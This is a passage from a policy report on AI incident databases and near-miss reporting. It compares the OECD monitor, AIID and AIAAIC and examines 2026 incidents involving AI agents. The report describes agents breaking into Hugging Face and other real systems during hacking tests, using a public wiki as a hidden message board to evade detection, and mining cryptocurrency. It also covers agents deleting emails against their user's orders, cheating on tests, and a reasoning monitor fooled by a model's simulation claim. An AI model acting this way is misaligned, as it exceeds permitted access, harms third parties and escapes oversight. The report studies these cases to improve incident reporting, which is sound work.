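AIM is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if AIM first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, AIM relabels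 the event a hazard.

To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event matches any of them. But AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or long investigation reported months later may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

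The MIT tracker further classifies the AIID's incidents by cause, including whether a person or an AI system was responsible and whether the harm was intentional, and by seven broad kinds of risk. Because the tracker draws on the AIID, finding a trend in both does not independently confirm it.

| Database | Source of entries | Who classifies them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions | Human editors | 1,460 incidents (about May 2026) |
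| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Human reviewers | At least 1,478 entries (by March 2026) |
| AIM | Automated news search | Language models | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (5 December 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID | Language model | Not a separate count |

The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used to study how organisations respond to AI incidents.

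All of the databases record severity poorly. AIM's software generates its severity label from up to three articles about an event, and the categories mostly concern physical harm. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers the whole database. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge from either the AIID or AIAAIC how serious an incident was. The US nuclear regulator scores how close an event came to disaster, but none of these databases does.

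### Different definitions of an incident

The OECD, unlike the AIID, does not count near harm as an incident. The harms it covers are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms a hazard. AIAAIC's definition includes potential harm, but only from events that become public. Its repository also accepts controversies, and one entry is about Adobe training an image generator on pictures made with competitors' software.

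In practice, the OECD's "hazard" category covers almost any worrying news, not just near misses. Five of the first eight entries that the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed for 5 December 2026 were hazards, but none of the five described an event in which something had almost gone wrong. They included a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, an investor's warning about human extinction and the launch of a fund to protect cryptocurrencies.

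One of the other three entries did describe a near miss. In Taiwan, a fraudster used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and police stopped the man from sending it. AIM labelled this an incident, so a researcher who used AIM's hazard count to measure near misses would have counted the speech and left out the attempted fraud.

### The OECD's reporting framework

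In 2025 the OECD published a standard form that could replace some of this guesswork with first-hand information. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that they started with 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AIID, AIM and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that covered important gaps.

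Only seven of the 29 items are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was involved
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The optional items include the name of the AI system, its developer, the country and the date. This makes the form easy for the public to complete, but a report with only the compulsory items might be useless for finding patterns. The only date on the form is when the event first occurred, so readers cannot distinguish slow detection from slow reporting. National authorities can make more items compulsory, and an international body should do so for reports from developers.

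The framework is meant for governments, national authorities and anyone else who runs a reporting system, and Perset and colleagues encourage authorities to test it. The first test was supposed to be AIM, which would accept reports from the public. But so far the framework has been more useful as a common vocabulary than as a source of reports. The OECD's account of its methods still describes public submission as under development, and there is little sign that regulators have adopted the form as it stands.

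### Rising counts and rising use

AIM's total grew from 14,530 in about May 2026 to about 19,660 in early December. An earlier OECD count put it at about 19,438 around 27 November, so AIM was then adding roughly 28 entries a day. The AIID added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, a little more than one a day.

The AIID has grown steadily, adding about 31 incidents a month between May 2024 and October 2025 and about 36 a month from then until May 2026. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using AI chatbots each week rose about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. The AIID's count probably didn't keep pace because it depends heavily on how much its contributors and editors can process, rather than because AI became much safer per user.

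The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing subjects with one another. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 groups, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share does not mean a danger is receding. If privacy cases rose from 100 out of 1,000 entries to 150 out of 3,000, their share would halve even though the number of cases had grown by 50%.

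AIM's website also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used, because a surge in articles about AI companies' share prices would make the incident rate seem to fall.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much difference a better measure can make. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They based the number of conversations on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They based the chatbots' behaviour on OpenAI's test results, which imply that about 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of the year. They applied these figures to all chatbots.

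| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by about two thirds even though harm per conversation fell. A government that looked only at the total might conclude that the companies' safeguards were failing, when the main cause was growing use. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The rest was too close to call.

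The totals are probably too high. OpenAI's test used "challenging" conversations, in which a chatbot is more likely than usual to respond badly. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although some of the best-known cases involve teenagers using chatbots designed as companions. Still, the calculation shows why an incident body should ask developers for usage figures as well as reports.

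Other researchers are trying to correct for public attention and reporting delays. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that estimates public interest from Google searches and adjusts for the days or months between an event and a report. It measures the use of driverless cars by the miles they drive in California. For deepfakes, it uses the number of people who have bookmarked popular deepfake software on a code-sharing site, which is a weak indicator of how many fake videos they make.

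### Misuse that the databases caught and missed

The databases have been fairly good for spotting new kinds of fraud. Editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) described deepfake fraud as a standard criminal business model before *The Guardian* covered their analysis in February 2026. According to *TIME*, reports of malicious uses of AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

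Incident reports can give later victims early warning, even though every entry describes past harm. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave more than €830,000 to fraudsters who used fake videos and images of Brad Pitt. A case like hers reaches a database only after the money has gone, but it can still help a bank elsewhere recognise the same trick.

The databases are poorly suited to recording abuse on a very large scale. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users create sexualised images of real women and children. TIME cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have produced more of them in three hours than AIM had entries of every kind by December 2026. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and platform data for harms this common, because a list of separate events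 cannot show how many people the harms affect.

The databases also could not show whether AI was making cyberattacks more frequent or more harmful. Attackers do not disclose how many targets they have tried to attack, and victims may never notice a failed attack. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classified the trend as unknown, and did the same for deepfake scams. The AIID could show that deepfake fraud had become a common method, but not whether an average person's risk of losing money to it had risen.

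Geography also affects which incidents the databases record. When Agarwal and Nene examined AIAAIC in 2024, 47% of its incidents were in the United States, 6% in China and 2% in India. The AIID relied most on American and British newspapers. Its editors have since searched more media in other languages, partly because scams often exploit people and institutions that only locals would trust. Even so, a dramatic failure of an American chatbot is far more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages people in a poor country.

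### Near misses and internal use

Journalists rarely hear about failures that harm nobody, and they hear even less about what happens when developers use their AI systems internally. According to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (НРАТ), the OECD's 2026 paper acknowledges that large AI companies keep most of their incident information confidential.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed how regulators, standards bodies and independent projects define, classify, monitor, report and analyse AI incidents, and surveyed companies' monitoring policies. They found no widely adopted system for near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely use them to detect danger. Their review of monitoring covered only AI systems already in public use, so it could not establish how well developers track near misses during internal testing.

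Developers have tools that could find near misses. Sidhu and colleagues describe software that screens user inputs and model outputs, followed by slower checks and regular reviews of the logs. But in one study of cloud services that run generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents, so a developer that relied only on its monitors might miss many events.

### Sending one report to several companies

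Outside researchers often discover hazards, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, before anyone is hurt. The same prompt may work on several companies' models, but reporting it to one company does not alert the others. A researcher who wants to alert them all might need a day or more to fill in a dozen different forms.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI in July, a single form designed to replace those forms. A person reporting a problem first answers a few questions about what kind of problem it is. Six items are compulsory, and up to 30 more appear only if relevant. The system then suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the person decides where to send it. Other software can read the report's format, so recipients do not have to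 retype it.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and designed FLARE-AI with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Anthropic and Google were among the developers they consulted. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its most promising feature for an international body is its routing, since a single report could reach the authorities in every country where people use the affected model. The system would not reveal a hazard that only a developer's staff could see.

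### Searching public posts for misaligned behaviour

Users of AI agents sometimes post screenshots when an agent lies to them or ignores an instruction. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tested whether such posts could provide a warning. They searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

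| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after a quick check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates and experiments | 698 |

A score of 5 meant clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with an ordinary mistake a less likely explanation, but it allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about the post. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a change to widely used free software, and when the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer. In another incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

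Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the quick check rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject does not fully explain the change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that models may have become more prone to such behaviour, more people may have been using agents, or users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. They had no measure of how many agents were in use, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

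The increase in reports is more reliable than the total. The researchers checked the scoring model against two human experts on 52 posts, and its scores matched the experts' joint scores slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other. But fewer than 0.5% of the posts that the model scored counted as credible reports. If it wrongly gave a high score to one post in 400, about half of the 895 reports would be false, and a test on 52 posts is too small to rule that out. A constant error rate would not explain the increase, however, because false reports would have grown only as fast as the number of posts.

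This method can be much faster than waiting for a newspaper article, and it catches small failures that journalists would ignore. But someone has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters and post about it. Some screenshots may be fake, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the model to mark down implausible ones. The researchers found no clear cases of models hiding their abilities in tests or pretending to be better aligned during training, because ordinary users do not see tests or training. A model that successfully deceived its user would not appear in the data.

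The Loss of Control Observatory, which Britain's AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Most of the incidents the Observatory has recorded caused no significant harm, according to Eastern Eye. If the Observatory counts incidents the same way as Shaffer Shane and colleagues, June had only about half as many as they found in the month to mid-March, and the July rise could be a recovery from a quiet month rather than a new peak.

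AIM recorded the Observatory's whole July count as a single incident. An international body that combined these sources would need to record how many events each entry covers. Otherwise, 300 cases of agents defying their users would count the same as one student cheating in an exam.

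## Testing both approaches on the AI agent incidents of 2026

About six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. A near-miss system could have shared that observation. Anthropic's models had by then broken into outside organisations' systems too, but nobody had noticed, so no one could have reported it. The main assessments published before July discussed models that cheat on tests, mostly as a reason to distrust the test results.

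### What happened and who knew when

Most of the known cases began in tests of hacking skill. A developer or contractor gives a model a target to break into, often a made-up company on a closed network, and switches off some of the usual safeguards to measure its full abilities. In several cases the network was not actually closed, or the agents found a way out. The dates below come from the companies' statements where available.

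| Case | Began | Who brought it to light | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME agent used company computers to mine cryptocurrency during training | 2025 | Alibaba's own firewall | 2025 | End of December 2025 |
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | Anthropic's follow-up review | August | 9 September |
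| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | April (earliest) | Anthropic's first review | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May | Outside researchers | By early September | Early September |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 real visa forms | May | Anthropic | By 9 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 8 July (reached the internet) | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (breach), 21 July (whose agents) |
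| An OpenAI model broke into a real website during a contractor's test | Not given | Irregular, the contractor | 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models went beyond the limits of a British government test | 25 July | Britain's AI Security Institute | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August |

Where someone was monitoring the affected systems, the case came to light within days. Where nobody was, it took between three and seven months.

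Hugging Face was monitoring its systems, but when it disclosed a weekend intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an alert on 19 July about agents inside its own systems led staff to a store of login details, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were investigating the same agents. The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

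Anthropic found its first three cases because of that announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had ended in a break-in. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The public registry's automatic checks removed the package, but the registry does not seem to have known where it came from. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

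The January case surfaced in August, while Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Irregular, a contractor, built the tests in which all four break-ins happened, and also ran the test in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the pattern as three breaches at three labs, all involving one vendor.

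Outsiders discovered the agents' activity on the German wiki. Reuters reported that researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agents had found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a programmers' site that anyone can edit. The software developer Simon Willison gives the researchers' timeline, in which agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and moved to DseWiki on 24 May. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used DseWiki as a private message board for roughly two months.

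eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, and not as a security incident. That suggests the company knew about it before the researchers published, though not for how long.

One of the visa forms arrived in May and the other nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also sent Philadelphia's police a fake tip about a homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as much less severe than the break-ins, with "minimal real-world impact". It also says the company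 notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

### What assessments had said

In February 2026, five months before the breach, the International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. This finding describes OpenAI's agents well, but Bengio and colleagues drew a lesson from it about measurement. An engineer who took the warning seriously would have double-checked the scores, but would have had no special reason to check whether the test machines could reach the internet.

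They also judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control permanently, although they were getting better at working alone. The breach does not contradict this, because OpenAI shut the agents down. Still, a reader in February might have concluded that the danger was distant.

The UN Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, ten days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a precise warning would have come late, because OpenAI's agents had first got online in May. The Panel's most relevant point was that governments depend on the test data developers choose to share. This applied to OpenAI's early signals, which were in the company's own logs. A government could have responded by asking for more access, but it would not have learned from the report what to look for.

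The most specific warnings were in developers' own documents. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model, describing how the model behaved in tests. According to one card, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for login details to finish a task. Anthropic calls this a milder form of the recklessness it later found in the break-ins. An assessment body could have read the cards, noticed that the behaviour recurred and asked what would happen if such a model reached a real network.

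Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment of this severity, partly because it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. So an assessment could have measured the danger in advance if someone had thought of this test.

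Assessments did better on capability. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already given good reason to expect that a leading model could carry out such an attack. It treats the model's choice to do so as a separate matter. A government that read this evidence in the spring could reasonably have prepared for criminals using AI to hack companies, but would have been less likely to prepare for a model doing so during its developer's own test.

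### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI reconstructed the earlier events from its records. On 20 April, agents wrote a file to an internal software service that they were not supposed to use that way. On 12 May, an agent left a message there asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI's report does not describe anyone noticing either event at the time, so a reporting system would have received no report of them.

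Staff did notice three later events. The table shows how much time passed from each event to the first break-in at Hugging Face, on 11 July. The last column assumes that OpenAI reported each event the day it happened and that an international body needed five working days to read the report, the same time NASA's aviation analysts need.

| Date | What staff noticed | Days before the break-in | Days left after screening |
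|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 46 | 39 |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the research network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | 14 | 8 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | 6 | 1 |

The May report would have been by far the most useful, because it would have left more than five weeks to warn other developers and testing contractors. About the same amount of time passed between United's near miss at Dulles and the crash of TWA 514. The July report would have reached an analyst on a Friday, the day before the break-in began.

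An analyst with access to the details might also have spotted a common cause. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open, and it tried to get online. The agent that left the message on 12 May also had a task it could not do with what it had. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

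Anthropic's cases fit the same pattern. Two of its models attacked real companies after having trouble reaching their fictional targets. Neither developer could have seen the whole pattern from its own records, but a body that received reports from both could have told every testing team to remove tasks with no permitted solution or to make sure an agent could give up.

OpenAI might not have sent the reports, though. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, the incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. Staff who saw no need to stop a test over an event would probably not have reported it abroad unless a rule required them to. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

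It is also unclear how OpenAI would have responded to outside advice. Its engineers closed the weaknesses they had found on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. An outside analyst might have urged a longer pause, but an international body without legal powers could not have ordered one.

Connecting the two companies sooner would also have helped, because agents were still taking control of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's name in its evidence, but OpenAI did not learn this until 20 July. If one body had held both OpenAI's report of 5 July and Hugging Face's report of 16 July, it might have connected them a few days earlier.

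For the Hugging Face breach, near-miss reports would have given the earliest warning that anyone could act on. The International AI Safety Report came months earlier, but it did not point to the hazard. The best near-miss report would have named the behaviour and the kind of test in time to check other tests of that kind.

### Whether others would have acted

A warning to other developers is useful only if they respond. The best evidence that they would comes from late July, when OpenAI's announcement led to the discovery of incidents at two other organisations in just over a week. Anthropic started its review two days after the announcement, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three cases by the next. It told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in involving OpenAI's model.

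In one of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. OpenAI (2026) describes the same mistake in its own case with the same contractor. Aviation alerts are meant to catch this kind of fault, since the first customer to notice it could have protected all the others by reporting it.

If a report of the May event at OpenAI had prompted Anthropic to react as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its earliest cases from April by the end of May, about eight weeks sooner than it did. It could then have fixed the connection before any later test. This is probably optimistic, because news that another company's models had hacked a well-known platform is a much stronger reason to search 141,006 test runs than a confidential note about an agent that got online.

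The ROME case gives more reason for doubt. At the end of December 2025, Alibaba's researchers reported in a technical paper that the agent had diverted computing power to mining and opened a connection to an outside machine without being asked to do either. Developers could read this more than six months before the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic began its review only in response to OpenAI.

A near-miss body could have improved on the paper by picking out the few relevant paragraphs and sending them to the people who run tests. The paper appeared a few weeks after the cut-off for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but an assessment body could have covered it that spring in a thematic brief or a short update. Both kinds of body had access to the information, but the near-miss body would have been faster.

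The British government's test shows how soon a new incident can follow the discovery of earlier ones. The AI Security Institute began the test on 25 July, the day after Anthropic found its three cases. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them exactly how they could use it. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the activity within about an hour. They eventually identified 19 events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions.

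On 30 July, Anthropic suggested that clear instructions about which systems were out of bounds would probably have prevented its own cases. An alert with that advice on 24 July might have led the institute to tighten its instructions, but by 30 July it was too late. The most useful warning in this case came from the institute's own monitoring, within three days of the start.

### What nobody noticed

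No reporting rule would have helped with Anthropic's January case when it happened, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test had a live internet connection. The fault was still there in April, when at least one more break-in took place, and nobody discovered it until July.

Someone had to look for the open connection, and an inspection of the test network in January would have found it whether or not a model had used it. Such an inspection is closer to the plant audit that Manuele describes than to a literature review or a near-miss report. An international body could ask developers to certify that they had done one, or an assessment body could have pointed out that nobody was publishing the results of such inspections.

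Finding incidents is also difficult. Anthropic's first review used an AI agent to search the records and missed the set that contained the January case. The company later tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the three incidents from that review. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. A developer that relied on such a monitor could therefore report a reassuringly low number of incidents because the monitor had missed some.

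Whether near-miss reporting could have prevented most of the visa forms depends on what Anthropic knew in May. If it noticed the first form then, a near-miss report could have led it to cut off access to the live site and prevent the other nineteen, with about three months of lead time. If nobody noticed until August or later, reporting would have come too late for all of them. An engineer would not have learned from either the International AI Safety Report or the Panel's report that this particular practice form could open a real one.

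DseWiki is different because the evidence was public from the start. Anyone who looked at the site in late May, seven weeks before the Hugging Face breach, could have seen agents posting there. OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated, but in both, agents used an unapproved channel to communicate, so the wiki was a warning about that behaviour even if it did not lead to the breach. A body that searched public websites, as WHO does for signs of disease, might have found the posts in June without waiting for OpenAI to report anything.

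The existing public databases did not do this. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) is an automated entry dated 4 September, after the researchers' discovery, and it gives the start of the incident as May 2023. The AI Incident Database dates the Claude Opus 4.7 break-in to 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it. Lead times calculated from these dates would be meaningless, because the wiki hijacking would appear to have gone unnoticed for more than three years and the break-in would appear to have been noticed the day it happened.

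### The first explanation was often wrong

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face referred to an attacker and wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or a freely available one. This description suggested misuse, but four days later the incident turned out to be misalignment in a company's own test. An incident body that sent misuse reports to the police and misalignment reports to AI researchers would have first sent this one to the police instead of the researchers.

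Anthropic also changed its mind about its three cases. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, after reading the records more closely and rerunning parts of them with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were ignoring signs that the targets were real. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

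Those experiments took about six weeks. A warning in July that identified the network connection as the cause would have been quick and useful, because closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins. But a developer that read only that warning might have kept training models the same way. Finding out why the models behaved as they did required the slower work that assessment bodies rely on and review.

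### A misuse case for comparison

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 covers people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO lists spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists among them. In one case, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, which makes it a near miss.

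Assessments warned of this danger first, and several developers had already added safeguards against it in 2025. Governments can learn from the blocked request that people do ask for such help and that a safeguard worked at least once, but not how often a request gets through.

Fast reporting would still have been useful, because a person whom one company turns away can try another, and the second company would benefit from knowing what to look for. Because Anthropic (2026) published its cases together, a competitor could have waited as long as nine months to hear about the earliest. Anthropic also estimates how much faster, more widely and more deeply each group could operate with AI than without it. These estimates could help an incident body decide which reports to circulate first.

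The comparison suggests that assessments are stronger where experts can imagine the harm and test a model's ability to contribute to it. Experts had thought about biological weapons for years. Fewer people had thought to test what a model would do in a broken hacking exercise, and the early signs of that problem came from small events.

### What the known cases leave out

Eight cases are too few to estimate how often either approach would succeed, and they are not independent. Nearly all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and five of the break-ins happened in tests run by one contractor.

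These incidents are also only the ones that came to light. Outside researchers soon found traces of OpenAI's agents on 12 more websites, according to Fortune. OpenAI has told the UN's trade agency about a model's activity on the agency's statistics site. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face. If so, a table of disclosed incidents makes the more open developers look more dangerous than the rest.

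Much of the record comes from the developers. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a long analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but according to Fortune, OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The case for near-miss reporting therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own account of what staff noticed in May and June.

Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The 39 days of warning depend on an analyst noticing the event of 26 May. OpenAI has since searched millions of records of its models' work and found that cheating became more common during the training that preceded the breach. Most of it was mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites. If OpenAI had reported every instance, the event of 26 May could have been one of thousands, and an analyst might have treated it as routine.

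## Deciding which events developers must report

Most existing laws require a developer to report an AI event only after it has caused serious harm. In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw that an agent had reached the internet without permission. This was the most useful early warning of the year, but none of these laws clearly covers it. An international body would need a lower threshold, but one high enough that its staff can read every report.

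### The existing rules

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of the largest general-purpose models, who must report "without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. The duties on general-purpose models began in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

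California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. The table also includes the White House task force's October instruction and a Chinese rule that took effect in November 2025 and covers cybersecurity incidents of all kinds, not AI in particular.

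| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities |
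| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A "serious incident" involving one of the largest general-purpose models | As above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
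| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same four categories | 72 hours in New York | State authorities |
| US task force instruction, October 2026 | "Incidents" | Immediately | A defence official is in charge of designing the channel |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | A cybersecurity incident that is at least "relatively major" | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure, provincial cyberspace authorities for most others |

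Under the EU code, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident, however late that is.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists helping authorities spot harmful patterns early as one of the article's aims. But Article 73 requires a report only after serious harm has occurred, so any warning comes too late for the first victims. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the guidance also requires reports of rights violations only if they are significant and on a large scale, as when a credit-scoring system excludes everyone from certain districts.

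The code of practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". However, under the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a company shares near-miss data only as background to a report on a serious incident, so it does not have to report near misses if no serious incident happens.

### California's fourth category

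California's law, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
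- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt. For example, a developer might have to report that its model switched off its monitoring during ordinary work and then lied about it, even if no harm followed. But the developer would first have to conclude that the model had been deceptive and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

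Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because a report is supposed to start the investigation that may be needed to tell whether a model was being deceptive or how dangerous an event was. Each added condition also makes an event less likely to qualify. If a company's lawyers thought there was a 60% chance that an event met each of the category's three main conditions, and the conditions were independent, there would be only a 22% chance that it met all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

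### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

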